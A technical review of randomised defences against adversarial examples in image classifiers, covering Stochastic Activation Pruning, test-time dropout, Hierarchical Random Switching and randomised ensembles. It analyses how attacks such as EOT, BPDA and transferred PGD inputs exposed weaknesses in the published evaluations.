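Dhillon and colleagues added SAP after every ReLU in a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. In most of their tests, the attacker used FGSM and averaged the gradient over 100 random prunings before taking the single step. Without pruning, the network had 89.8% accuracy on clean images, and 66.3% and 56.4% under attack at budgets of 1/255 and 2/255. With SAP, these figures were 83.3%, 78.5% and 72.7%. SAP raised accuracy by 12.8 points at 4/255 but lowered it by 5.2 points at 16/255.

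Dhillon and colleagues then combined SAP with a mild form of adversarial training, in which one fifth of the training images were attacked with a budget of 2/255. This network had 75.0% clean accuracy without SAP and 74.1% with it. Under attack, SAP made little difference at small budgets but added 7.8 points at 16/255 and 7.9 points at 32/255. In the ordinary network, SAP had helped at budgets of 1/255 to 4/255 and hurt at 16/255. They call the benefits of the two methods additive, which is hard to reconcile with these results. The gains at 16/255 and 32/255 also come from a one-step attack at two and four times the usual limit of 8/255, so they are little evidence of robustness to PGD.

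SAP also had mixed effects on agents that play Atari games. Without an attack, it lowered the score in all six games, by between 4.5% and 65.8%. Under an attack with a budget of 1/255, it raised the score in five of the six, by 10% in Assault and by 3,426% in Bowling. These increases are relative to the undefended agent's score under the same attack, so they can be very large when that score is close to zero.

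Dhillon and colleagues tried several other sources of randomness on the same CIFAR-10 network, including random scaling of the weights, noise in the activations and random pruning of weights instead of activations. None matched SAP, and for most perturbation budgets they did worse than no defence. Dhillon and colleagues described why SAP worked when the others failed as an open question.

A further experiment compared two versions of an iterative attack with steps of 1/255. One averaged each gradient over ten prunings, and the other was built on the unpruned network. The table shows the accuracy of each network.

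| Budget | No pruning | SAP, attack built on SAP | SAP, attack built on the unpruned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.8% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 1/255 | 66.3% | 82.0% | 75.2% |
| 2/255 | 50.1% | 80.2% | 67.0% |
| 4/255 | 31.0% | 76.7% | 50.8% |

At a budget of 4/255, attacking SAP directly lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, while adversarial inputs transferred from the unpruned network lowered it by 32.5. A white-box attacker has the weights and can switch the pruning off, so SAP's robust accuracy at this budget was at most 50.8%. A transfer attack being more effective than a white-box attack is one of Athalye and colleagues' five signs of obfuscated gradients. Dhillon and colleagues noticed the difference and attributed it to the noise and computation involved in attacking SAP directly, but they did not treat it as a problem for the defence.

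Noise was certainly part of the problem. At a budget of 1/255, the iterative attack takes only one step, so it is the same as FGSM except that it averages over ten prunings instead of 100. SAP's accuracy was 82.0% with ten prunings and 78.5% with 100, still higher than the 75.2% under the transferred attack. In a separate test, 1,000 prunings lowered accuracy further, although SAP remained more accurate than the unpruned network at budgets of 1/255 and 2/255. One backward pass for 512 images took about 20 seconds on eight graphics processors, so a single attack step took over half an hour with 100 prunings and about six hours with 1,000.

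### The 2018 attack

Athalye and colleagues criticised SAP's designers for testing it only with a single gradient step. The published SAP paper does include the iterative test above, but with four steps at 4/255 it was hardly stronger than a single step. Athalye and colleagues ran PGD until it converged and averaged each gradient over ten prunings. They also had to fix a numerical fault. SAP divides by each activation's chance of surviving, so the gradient can become enormous when that chance is close to zero.

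Their attack left 9% accuracy at a budget of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031. Under a stricter test, in which an attack had to fool the network on all ten runs, accuracy at 0.031 was still below 10%. Robustness was about the same at each of the several pruning levels they tried. They reported no result for SAP combined with adversarial training, so they did not challenge the gains at 16/255 and 32/255.

SAP looked like a simple case of a defence that EOT had broken, and the result stood for two years.

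### The 2020 erratum

Guneet Dhillon, who had helped design SAP, and Nicholas Carlini, who had helped attack it, later found that the 2018 attack had run against a faulty copy of the defence (*Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, 2020). SAP's designers had averaged the network's output over several runs before choosing a label. The copy left out this averaging and doubled the number of draws to compensate.

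Doubling the draws makes the network much less random. In the four-activation example, drawing eight times instead of four raises the average number of surviving activations from 2.6 to 3.3 and cuts the total variance from 9.9 to 2.4. So the attackers tested a network much closer to the unpruned one than SAP's designers intended.

Against a correct version of SAP, the old attack reached its target class less than 50% of the time. Dhillon and Carlini then built adversarial inputs on the unpruned network and transferred them to SAP, which raised targeted success to 70%. Finally, they used BPDA, ignoring the pruning in the backward pass, which reduced SAP's accuracy to 0.1%. This last figure isn't directly comparable with the other two, which measure only targeted successes, but it shows that SAP fails.

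The 2018 study was therefore right that SAP gives almost no protection, but wrong that averaging gradients over ten prunings had broken SAP as its designers described it. Testing a defence requires both a strong attack, which the original tests lacked, and a faithful copy of the defence, which the re-test lacked.

### Why the unpruned network helps the attacker

SAP works without retraining because every pruned network uses the original weights and the scaling keeps each layer's expected output the same. This also makes it easy to attack, since an adversarial input that the original network misclassifies by a wide margin will usually fool most of the pruned versions too. The attacker can also compute an exact gradient for the original network in one backward pass, without sampling or dividing by tiny numbers.

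EOT relies on the gradient of an average being equal to the average of the gradients, which assumes that the distribution of the random draw does not depend on the image. This holds for Gaussian noise and random resizing, but not for SAP, which computes each activation's chance of surviving from the activations themselves. When the attacker changes a pixel, both the survivors' values and the odds of surviving change. Ordinary backpropagation treats the draw as fixed, so averaging its gradients over many prunings still misses the change in the odds.

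In the example, raising an activation by a small amount raises its expected output after pruning by the same amount, so the correct derivative is 1. If the attacker's software backpropagates through the survivors and their scaling factors, the derivative averages only 0.76 for the activation of 4 and 0.24 for the activation of 1. This happens because a small activation that survives has nearly the same value whatever its original size. Its original size mainly affects its chance of surviving, which this calculation leaves out. More draws do not correct the error, because each has the same bias.

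An attacker can avoid the bias by treating the scaling factors as constants. The derivative for the activation of 1 is then 2.91 when the activation survives and zero when it doesn't, which averages to 1 but is very noisy. BPDA's substitute gives exactly 1 every time, so for a single layer this approximation is better than the gradient it replaces.

The substitute is only approximate across a whole network because of the ReLU error described earlier. That error also limits plain transfer, since the unpruned network's activations diverge from those of the pruned one. BPDA keeps the real pruning in the forward pass, so the attacker computes each gradient from activations that the defence produces. This probably explains much of its advantage over transfer.

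An attacker would find the same shortcut harder to use against a defence with no natural "unrandomised" version. In *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) call the underlying network a "centralized surrogate". They designed their own defence, described in the next section, to have no such network.

### Dropout at test time

Members of the same group had earlier proposed a simpler kind of random pruning. In *Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018) leave ordinary dropout on when the network classifies an image. They apply it to one layer near the end of the network and divide the remaining activations by 1 − r′, where r′ is the share of activations removed at test time. To choose r′, the defender trains the network with the dropout rate that gives the best clean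 accuracy, then raises r′ step by step until clean accuracy has fallen by the largest acceptable amount.

On MNIST, removing half the layer's activations cut the success rate of a targeted Carlini–Wagner attack from 100% to 13.89% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points. On CIFAR-10, removing 70% cut the success rate to 43.33%, with clean accuracy of about 77%. The group's own version of SAP, at nearly the same clean accuracy, cut it only to 77.78%. These CIFAR-10 success rates are all multiples of 1/90, which suggests that the test used about 90 attacks.

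Wang and colleagues gave the attacker the network and both dropout rates, and the attack computed its gradients on randomly pruned networks. But they don't report averaging gradients over several prunings at each step. The Carlini–Wagner attack also makes minimal changes to the input, which are easy to undo, as with random resizing. Against FGSM on CIFAR-10, most of the benefit came from using dropout in training, which lowered the attack's success rate from 32.48% to 15.87%. Keeping dropout on at test time lowered it only slightly further, to 13.89%.

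Other tests found no such benefit from dropout. Dhillon and colleagues trained ResNet-20 networks with it and attacked them using gradients averaged over many random draws. The networks were no more robust than the original, whether dropout was on or off at test time. The researchers suspect that training with dropout teaches the network to produce similar outputs whichever activations are missing, which would leave an attacker with little uncertainty. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) also reports that training with a dropout rate of 0.5 made no significant difference for networks that detect intrusions into computer systems.

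Wang and colleagues explain their results by the variance of the gradient, which was much larger with their dropout than with SAP. A larger variance, they argue, makes it harder for an attacker to find a useful direction. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, give this idea a geometric form. For a linear classifier, the distance an attacker must move the input to change its label is

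m / (‖g‖ · cos α)

where m is the right label's lead over the wrong one, g is the gradient of that lead for the defender's draw, and α is the angle between the attack and the direction that reduces the lead fastest. With no randomness, the attacker can make α zero. With randomness, the attacker computes the direction from one set of draws and the defender uses another, so α is larger and the attack has further to go.

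The formula also shows how quickly averaging helps. Let μ be the average gradient, v the total variance of the gradient from a single draw, and k the number of draws the attacker averages over. If the noise is spread over many dimensions, the distance grows by a factor of about

√( 1 + v / (k · ‖μ‖²) )

compared with an attack along the exact average gradient. Suppose that v is nine times ‖μ‖², which is a very noisy gradient. An attacker who uses one draw must make a change 3.2 times as long. With ten draws the factor is 1.4, and with 100 it is 1.04. The number of draws the defender averages over does not appear in the formula, which fits Däubener and Fischer's finding that it has no influence on robustness.

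They also argue that more draws can never remove the effect of randomness completely. In this simple case, though, the effect left after 100 draws is negligible. High gradient variance therefore protects mainly against attackers who do not average over draws, and even they can defeat a defence whose gradient variance is low. In a 2019 comparison, Wang and colleagues put SAP in a single layer and found that it hardly changed the gradient from run to run. They measured a 100% attack success rate against both SAP and test-time dropout at a perturbation size of 8/255. The section on why the protection is partial describes a related 2022 test of randomised defences without EOT.

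Dropout at test time can also be used to estimate uncertainty. In Monte Carlo dropout, the defender runs the network many times with different activations missing, averages the predictions, and measures uncertainty by how much the runs disagree. This imitates a Bayesian neural network with relatively little computation. Several researchers had reported that such networks resist adversarial inputs, or at least give uncertain predictions on them.

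Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined the code behind some of these claims and found implementation errors. After they fixed the errors, the evidence of robustness disappeared. They then trained their own networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, using Monte Carlo dropout and three other Bayesian methods. Simple PGD attacks defeated all four methods. Using uncertainty to detect adversarial inputs also failed, even when the attacker tried only to cause a wrong label and not to evade detection.

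Feng and colleagues recommend that the attacker compute the loss from the averaged predictions, instead of averaging the gradients of separate losses. This attacks the averaged prediction, which the defender uses to choose the label. Sitawarin and colleagues had found a similar change useful against random image transformations. This change also matters for SAP, whose designers average several runs too.

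Designers of newer random defences usually test them with methods from this history. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence based on random filters, combines BPDA with EOT and reports 60.19% accuracy under PGD on one ImageNet-type network at 4/255. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) attacks its randomised CIFAR-10 network with 100 steps of PGD, five restarts and five draws per gradient, and reports 76.10% accuracy. It also uses a query-based attack and a transfer attack, with the transferred inputs built on a separate ResNet-50. Against SAP, the most damaging transferred inputs came from the defended network itself with its randomness switched off. That version is a closer substitute for the defended network than an unrelated network is, and trying it takes almost no extra effort.

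## Several copies of each block, one picked at random: Hierarchical Random Switching

Stochastic Activation Pruning failed partly because the attacker could switch off the pruning and attack the network underneath. In 2019, Wang and colleagues designed Hierarchical Random Switching (HRS) to have no single underlying network. They split a network into consecutive blocks of layers, train several copies of each block with different weights, and pick one copy of each block at random for every input. The chosen copies form a complete network with the original architecture, called a path.

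HRS's largest version for CIFAR-10 has two blocks with 30 copies each, which gives 30 × 30 = 900 paths. Each input goes through only one path, so classifying it takes no more computation than it would with one copy of each block. But the defender has to store every copy, which takes 30 times as much memory. In TechTalks' *How randomness can protect neural networks against adversarial attacks* (2019), Pin-Yu Chen, one of HRS's designers, argues that a more robust network needs more capacity anyway.

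### Training from the bottom up

A defender can't simply train 30 networks, cut them up and mix the pieces. Two networks that start from different random weights may learn similar features but arrange them differently, so the upper half of one can't make sense of what the lower half of the other passes up. HRS solves this by training the blocks in order, starting with the one nearest the image:

1. Train 30 complete networks from different random weights. Keep the first block of each, freeze its weights and discard the rest.
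2. Put a new second block on top and train it while the first block switches at random among its 30 frozen copies.
3. Repeat the second step until there are 30 second blocks.

Each copy of the second block has then learned to work with all 30 copies of the first, so every combination should classify well. The procedure takes 60 training runs and produces 900 paths. Each further block with 30 copies adds 30 runs and multiplies the number of paths by 30.

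| Blocks, with 30 copies each | Training runs | Paths | Chance that two random paths share no copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 96.7% |
| 2 | 60 | 900 | 93.4% |
| 3 | 90 | 27,000 | 90.3% |

With more blocks, two paths are also slightly more likely to share at least one (last column). If two paths share a block, an input that fools one is more likely to fool the other.

The position of the cut matters more. By default, the code Wang published as *Hierarchical Random Switching* puts all the convolution layers and the first fully connected layer in the first block, and only the last two layers in the second. In the small CIFAR-10 network that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) describe in *AdvMS*, a follow-up by the same group, this first block would hold over 90% of the weights. Two paths with the same first block therefore do almost the same computation, and an attacker faces something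 closer to 30 different networks than 900.

An earlier design shows how much a shared first component can matter. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2018) proposed inserting noise-removing autoencoders at random points in a network. Its MNIST network had three points where an autoencoder could be present or absent, giving eight arrangements. Carlini–Wagner inputs built against the arrangement with all three autoencoders fooled it 97.7% of the time. The same inputs fooled the other arrangements that kept the first autoencoder, which is applied to the image, 77.5% to 95.9% of the time. They succeeded at most 0.3% of the time when that autoencoder was missing but at least one other remained.

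### The argument that there is no central network

Pruning, dropout and Gaussian noise all disturb one underlying network, whereas in HRS no path is more central than any other. Wang and colleagues expect this to make attacks harder because of two experiments. In the first, moving an image in a random direction rarely produced an adversarial input. In the second, networks of the same design with different random starting weights had different weak spots. They conclude that an attacker must find a weakness common to all the paths, which they call "strictly more difficult" than fooling one fixed network.

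But the attacker doesn't need to fool every path. An input that fools 700 of the 900 works 78% of the time. The copies' weak spots also overlap, as Mądry and colleagues' transferred attacks showed. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) found that adversarial inputs built on one retrained copy still worked on the target, though less often. Building them on several copies at once made them nearly as effective as a direct attack. A white-box attacker on HRS already has all the copies, so they don't have to train any.

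The attacker can also use the average of all the paths as a central network. With two blocks of 30 copies each, the attacker can compute this average's gradient exactly by running the image through each copy of the first block once, passing each result through all 30 copies of the second, adding up the 900 losses and backpropagating. When the second block is only two small layers, most of the computation is in the 30 passes through the first block. The total is about three times the computation of EOT with ten random paths, and there is no sampling error. Adam and colleagues had made a similar criticism of an older defence that chose among eight autoencoders, saying that averaging over so few choices would add a trivial amount of computation.

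HRS can still protect the network to the extent that its copies have different weak spots, because even an attacker with an exact gradient can't find a change that fools all the copies if none exists.

### The version with one block

In *Block Switching*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), from the same group, test a simpler design that switches only the lower part of the network and keeps one fixed upper part. They train five complete networks, keep each one up to the first fully connected layer, and train a new upper part to work with all five. This second stage took one pass through the training data on MNIST and five on CIFAR-10.

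Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 78.73%, compared with an average of 78.97% for the five original networks. The success rate of a targeted Carlini–Wagner attack fell from 100% to 22.2%, while pruning in one layer lowered it only to 93.3%. Switching among nine copies lowered the success rate to 12.1%, although most of the improvement came from the first four or five.

Wang and colleagues explain the result by how the gradient varies from run to run. With pruning, the gradient values for a given pixel cluster around a single peak, whereas with Block Switching they form several peaks over a wider range, as one would expect from several different networks. The researchers also point out that an attacker should aim for the highest average success over the random choices. But they test only FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner attack, and don't average gradients over several paths at each step.

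Results against the Carlini–Wagner attack are weak evidence that Hierarchical Random Switching is robust, because the group's test-time dropout also did well against that attack but later failed completely against PGD.

### The 2019 comparison

Wang and colleagues tested HRS on CIFAR-10 against PGD, which used the usual training loss, and CW-PGD, which used the loss from the Carlini–Wagner attack. Both had a budget of 8/255. HRS with 900 paths had 78.69% clean accuracy, compared with 79.17% for the undefended network. PGD succeeded against it 51.1% of the time and CW-PGD 54.5%. Against networks defended with pruning, dropout or Gaussian noise, the success rate was 100%.

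The comparison did not use the other defences at their strongest. It applied pruning to only one layer, and its Gaussian noise was about a tenth as strong as in Random Self-Ensemble, presumably because the small network lost too much accuracy with more noise. The 100% success rate against Gaussian noise is therefore not a test of Random Self-Ensemble as Liu and colleagues designed it.

A second comparison covers several perturbation budgets. The middle column shows the standard deviation of the gradient across runs, averaged over the input values. The last column shows the share of PGD attacks that failed, averaged over the budgets.

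| Defence | Variation of the gradient | Attacks that failed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 29.2% |
| Pruning | 0.03 | 29.4% |
| Dropout, 10% removed | 0.11 | 29.6% |
| Dropout, 30% removed | 0.23 | 29.6% |
| Dropout, 70% removed | 0.52 | 32.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.64 | 39.9% |
| HRS, 10 × 10 | 0.74 | 61.0% |
| HRS, 20 × 20 | 0.79 | 66.7% |
| HRS, 30 × 30 | 0.80 | 69.7% |

The undefended network resists 29.2% of attacks because the average includes budgets too small to fool it reliably.

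Wang and colleagues conclude that the more the gradient varies, the better the defence works. The correlation is clear but uneven. Between no defence and heavy dropout, the variation rises from 0 to 0.52, but the share of failed attacks rises by only three percentage points. The share rises by 30 points between Gaussian noise and the largest HRS network, although the variation rises by just 0.16. The kind of variation seems to matter as well as the amount, which supports the argument about having no central network. Noise around one central gradient partly cancels over the many steps of an attack, but the gradients of separately trained blocks may be much less similar to each other.

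The same correlation is also a reason for caution, because a gradient that varies this much may just be obfuscated. Wang and colleagues deny that HRS depends on gradient obfuscation, and they tested it against two adaptive attacks to support their claim.

### Attackers who know about the switching

The first adaptive attack was EOT with ten random paths per step. The second attacked a single path, chosen in advance and used at every step. Against pruning, dropout or noise, the equivalent attack keeps the randomness fixed. Wang and colleagues report that the adaptive attacks broke the other random defences, while HRS remained effective against both.

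The fixed-path attack is a weak test of HRS because it ignores most of what a white-box attacker knows. It fits the input to one path and relies on that input transferring to the others.

EOT is the right kind of attack, but ten paths is a small sample. In a 30 × 30 network, ten random draws include on average fewer than nine of the 30 copies of the first block. Over many steps the attacker would eventually sample all of them, but their effects add up only if each step is small enough.

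The step size may have prevented this. In Wang's published code, the default budget is 8/255, or 0.031, and the default step is 0.1. If both use the same pixel scale, as the options suggest, one step is larger than the whole allowed range, which is only 0.063 wide from edge to edge. A pixel value at the bottom of the range that moves up by 0.1 overshoots the top, and the projection then puts it at the top edge. After every step, each value therefore sits at whichever edge the latest gradient points to, wherever it was before. The final change is

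δ = ε · sign(last gradient)

apart from values that reach the limits of black or white. The 99 earlier steps matter only because they determine where the attacker computes the last gradient. With ordinary PGD, that gradient comes from a single path, and with EOT it comes from ten.

Such an attack could still defeat pruning or light noise, because their gradients are similar from run to run. It would do much worse against HRS, where the last gradient may fit the next path poorly. With a step of 0.003, the final change would combine the gradients of many paths even without EOT. Repeating the test with smaller steps and an exact average over all 900 paths would show how much of HRS's advantage comes from this setting.

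### Why targeted attacks favour switching

All of Wang and colleagues' attacks were targeted, so any wrong answer other than the target label counted as a success for the defence. Suppose an altered image gets the target label on 450 of 900 paths, another wrong label on 200 and the right label on 250. The attack fails 50% of the time, but the network is right only 28% of the time. HRS's robust accuracy could therefore be considerably lower than 48.9%, the share of PGD attacks that failed.

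Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones against any network, as *Everywhere Attack* (2025) notes, but the difference is especially large when an input has to work on more than one network. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found that a different network rarely gives a targeted input its target label. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), which Chen also worked on, compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that untargeted attacks transferred significantly better than targeted ones.

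*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) used a set-up closer to HRS that included two copies of the same network trained from different random weights. Across the networks it tested, one-step FGSM inputs transferred best, and inputs from an iterative attack aimed at the least likely class transferred worst. So an iterative targeted attack is close to the best case for a defence that switches between trained copies.

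Targeted attacks had transferred poorly partly because researchers stopped them after too few steps, according to 2021 work described in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023). Targeted inputs transferred much better with more steps and a simpler loss that only raises the target class's raw score. An attacker could use both changes against HRS.

### What a 51% success rate means

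Even if no attack could succeed more than 51.1% of the time, HRS would be only a partial defence. More than half of attempts would still produce the wrong label the attacker chose, with each pixel value changed by at most 8/255.

The figure also assumes that the attacker gets one try. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found that randomised smoothing was less robust to repeated tries than a version that used the same noise every time.

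How much repeated tries help an attacker against HRS depends on how the successes are spread over the images. If every adversarial input fooled 51.1% of the paths, two tries would succeed at least once 76% of the time and five tries 97%. If instead 51.1% of the inputs fooled every path and the rest fooled none, extra tries would gain nothing, but switching would give no protection for about half of the images. The actual spread is probably somewhere between these extremes. A white-box attacker can also test inputs privately on all 900 paths and submit only those that fool the most paths.

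### The efficiency score

A defender can usually buy robustness with clean accuracy, by adding more noise for example, which makes defences hard to compare. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a defence efficiency score:

score = Δd / (Δt + 0.002)

Δd is the increase in the share of attacks that fail and Δt is the clean accuracy lost, both as fractions. The 0.002 limits the effect of chance when the loss is close to zero. Chen told TechTalks that the aim was to get as much robustness as possible for a loss of, say, one point of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the average scores were 35.4 for HRS, 7.4 for adversarial training, 6.2 for Gaussian noise and 0.8 for dropout. The score for Gaussian noise means some settings stopped attacks, even though the setting in the main comparison stopped none at 8/255.

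When little accuracy is lost, the score is very sensitive to small changes in that loss. For HRS with 900 paths, Δd is 0.489 under PGD and Δt is 0.0048, so the score is about 72. With the same robustness, the score would drop to about 29 if HRS lost one more percentage point of accuracy, and rise to 245 if it lost none.

Random starting weights alone can produce a difference as large as the 0.48 points of accuracy that HRS lost. In the Block Switching experiments, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 78.31% accuracy and the five networks used to build the defence averaged 78.97%, a difference of 0.66 points between undefended networks of the same design.

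A less robust defence can also get a higher score. At 8/255, adversarial training stopped 56.6% of attacks in Wang and colleagues' tests and lost 7.11 points of accuracy, for a score of about 7.7. It stopped more attacks than HRS but scored about a ninth as much. A defence that stopped only 2% of attacks without losing any accuracy would score 10. The score is useful for someone who can't give up any accuracy, but anyone choosing a defence also needs to see the share of attacks stopped and the accuracy lost.

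### Reprogramming

Wang and colleagues also tested HRS against adversarial reprogramming, in which an attacker makes someone else's network do a different task. In this test, the attacker tried to make a CIFAR-10 classifier recognise MNIST digits by training an extra layer that converted each digit into an input for the network, and matching the ten object classes to the ten digits. The defence works if accuracy on the digits stays low. Wang and colleagues reported that HRS was effective and called it the first defence against this attack.

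Reprogramming is harder for the attacker than fooling the network on one image, because the same transformation has to work for every digit and on every path. But training the transformation takes many steps, during which it can adapt to many different paths, so the test is somewhat more informative than an attack built on a single path.

The test gave the attacker full access to the network, but reprogramming is meant to steal computation from an online service, and an attacker who has the weights could run the network at home. In *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022) knew of no earlier defence against reprogramming besides HRS, and criticised its evaluation for covering only this unrealistic case. On ordinary networks, they found that attackers who could only send queries did almost as well as those with full access, losing between 0.3 and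 5.8 points of accuracy. They didn't test HRS themselves, but proposed a different defence that watches for users who send many similar queries.

### Re-tests and related designs

Nobody outside the group appears to have published a re-test of HRS with a stronger attack, so the figures of 51.1% and 54.5% come from its designers' own attacks. Wang invited other researchers to try in September 2019, and shared two trained CIFAR-10 networks in March 2021. Nobody has shown that HRS fails completely, as pruning did.

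The nearest substitute is a test of a similar defence in *Robust Ensemble Model Training via Random Layer Sampling Against Adversarial Attack* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2020). The defence keeps two copies of every layer, picks one copy of each at random, and averages the predictions of ten random paths. The paper also tests attacks on several paths together. The table shows the accuracy of its ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. FGSM and PGD were limited to perturbations of about 1.3/255, a sixth of the usual limit.

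| Paths attacked together | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.1% | 70.9% | 91.7% |
| 5 | 60.5% | 65.3% | 84.5% |
| 10 | 58.7% | 60.9% | 82.3% |
| 15 | 63.1% | 60.2% | 81.7% |

When the attacker used only one path, one-step FGSM did more damage than PGD, which is a sign of obfuscated gradients. With 15 paths, PGD was the stronger attack, as is normal, and lowered accuracy by almost 11 points. The network still did much better than an undefended one, which had 36.4% accuracy under PGD, but results at such a small budget are weak evidence of robustness at 8/255.

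Lee and colleagues argue that with M copies of each of L layers, the defender has only a one in Mᴸ chance of drawing the path the attacker used. This is true but not very reassuring, because different paths can share many layers. With two copies of each layer, two random paths share half their layers on average, so an attack on one has a good chance of affecting the other. HRS has 30 copies of each block, so its paths overlap far less.

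HRS's training also does nothing to make the copies' weak spots differ, beyond starting them from different random weights. Adam and colleagues tried to do this directly by training pairs of small MNIST networks to have gradients at right angles to each other. They trained other pairs to have parallel gradients. The median share of attacks that transferred was about 17% for the right-angle pairs and 92% for the parallel pairs.

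Cai, Ning and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble-in-One*, likewise warn that networks trained independently learn similar features. Their design keeps copies of every layer, so a ResNet-20 with two copies of each has about two million paths. They alter training images to exploit the weaknesses of one path, then train other paths to classify those images correctly. The defender can keep choosing paths at random after training, but accuracy then fluctuates by one or two points. Cai and colleagues prefer to use random switching only during training, then keep one path and discard the rest. They report that the resulting network was more robust than ensembles of eight networks from earlier methods.

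Wang and colleagues, who also designed HRS, later turned to adversarial training. In *AdvMS*, they train several complete networks on adversarial inputs and pick one at random for each image. Going from one network to two helped a great deal, and each further network helped less. With five networks, the attack success rate at 8/255 fell from 100% to about 25%, while clean accuracy fell by less than three points. Adversarial training alone lowered clean accuracy by 15 points for the same effect. These tests included EOT with ten draws, so some of the doubts about HRS's evaluation apply here too.

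*No TPU Left Behind* (2025) applies switching between trained copies to a different threat, side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from physical signals such as a chip's power use. It trains several versions of each protected layer and chooses among them at random. Accuracy fell by at most 1.3 points, but training one small MNIST network with eight versions per layer took 30 times as long.

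## Picking one of several whole networks at random

A randomised ensemble, such as AdvMS, has M complete networks, f₁ to f_M, and probabilities α₁ to α_M that add up to 1. For each input, the defender picks one network at random according to these probabilities and returns its output.

The attacker must choose a single change δ before the draw, so the robust accuracy on an image x with label y is

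1 − max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of Σᵢ αᵢ · [ fᵢ(x + δ) ≠ y ]

The bracket is 1 if network i gives a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. The attacker therefore looks for the change that fools the networks whose probabilities add up to the most. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a change that fools only the first network lowers accuracy to 50%, and one that fools the first and third lowers it to 30%.

An averaging ensemble runs every network on every image, adds up their scores and returns the class with the highest total. It needs the same storage as a randomised ensemble but M times the computation. It is also a fixed function of the image, and a single overconfident member can make its output wrong. Suppose an attacker can fool only network A on half of the images and only network B on the other half. Each network alone has 50% robust accuracy, and so does a random choice between them. If the fooled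 network is always much more confident than the other, the averaging ensemble misclassifies every image.

### Two networks

With two networks, A and B, every image falls into one of five cases. The table shows the robust accuracy of each network and of an even mixture.

| Within the budget, the attacker can fool | A alone | B alone | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B, but never both with one change | 0% | 0% | 50% |
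| both with one change | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| only A | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| only B | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| neither | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The mixture does better than either network alone only in the top row. If the attacker can fool only one of the networks, the mixture's result is the average of their two results, so adding a weak network to a strong one gives a worse result than using the strong one alone.

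How often the top row applies depends on how much the networks' weak spots overlap. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, an attack that changed ten bytes of a file succeeded against the detector 90% of the time when built on the detector itself, and 35% of the time when built on a copy trained from a different random seed. At those rates, an attack built on one of two such copies would succeed 62.5% of the time against an even mixture of them. An attacker who considers both copies can do at least as well.

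### An attacker who pays for each change

In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) give a method for choosing which networks to mix when there are two classes, which the general argument for mixed strategies does not provide. Their attacker's score is the error rate it causes minus λ times a penalty, with λ between 0 and 1. The penalty is either the share of images the attacker alters or the average size of its changes.

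They first prove that this game has no pair of fixed strategies, one classifier and one attack, that are each the best reply to the other. The best attack moves images near the border between the classes across it and leaves the rest unchanged. After the attack, the strip beside the border has no images of its own class left, so the defender does better by relabelling the strip. This moves the border, so the old attack is no longer the best one.

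Their second theorem uses this instability to build a defence. It starts with any fixed classifier h₁ and the best attack on it, and defines h₂ as the best classifier against that attack. The defender then picks h₁ with probability α and h₂ with probability 1 − α. When the attacker is penalised for the share of images altered, its payoff is strictly lower against this mixture than against h₁ alone, provided that α is larger than both λ and 1 − λ. A similar result holds when the attacker is penalised for the length of its changes.

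The condition on α explains the gain. Adding h₂ makes new attacks possible, but they don't fool h₁, so each succeeds only with probability 1 − α. Since α is larger than 1 − λ, this probability is smaller than the penalty λ, and the attacker does better by not attacking. Attacks on h₁ that used to succeed every time now succeed less often.

The theorem therefore requires a penalty, λ, for changing an image. The usual attacker may change every image within the budget without penalty, so λ is 0, α would have to be larger than 1, and the theorem does not apply. If the penalty is small, the gain is also small, because the attacker's payoff on each image falls by at most 1 − α, which is less than λ. Pinot and colleagues summarise the result as showing that a randomised classifier can outperform any deterministic one, but they have proved this only against an attacker who is penalised for changing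 images.

### Boosted adversarial training

The practical version of the recipe is boosted adversarial training (BAT):

1. Train a network h₁ with ordinary adversarial training.
2. Attack h₁ with PGD and save the altered training images.
3. Train a second network, h₂, on these saved images in the normal way, without generating new attacks.
4. For each input, use h₁ with probability 0.8 and h₂ with probability 0.2. Pinot and colleagues found these probabilities by trying a range of values.

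They tested the mixture against a 100-step PGD attack with perturbations of up to 8/255. The mixture has only two networks, with known probabilities, so the attack could average over them exactly instead of sampling. On CIFAR-10, the mixture had 55% robust accuracy and 80% clean accuracy, compared with 42% and 83% for an adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes, robust accuracy rose from 26% to 40%.

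Arithmetic shows that the CIFAR-10 attack was too weak. Suppose an attacker ignores h₂ and attacks only h₁. If h₁ is as robust as the adversarially trained network in the comparison, the attack fools it on 58% of images. The mixture can classify those images correctly only when it draws h₂, which happens 20% of the time. Its accuracy is then at most 42% + 0.2 × 58% = 53.6%, below the 55% measured with the attack designed for the mixture.

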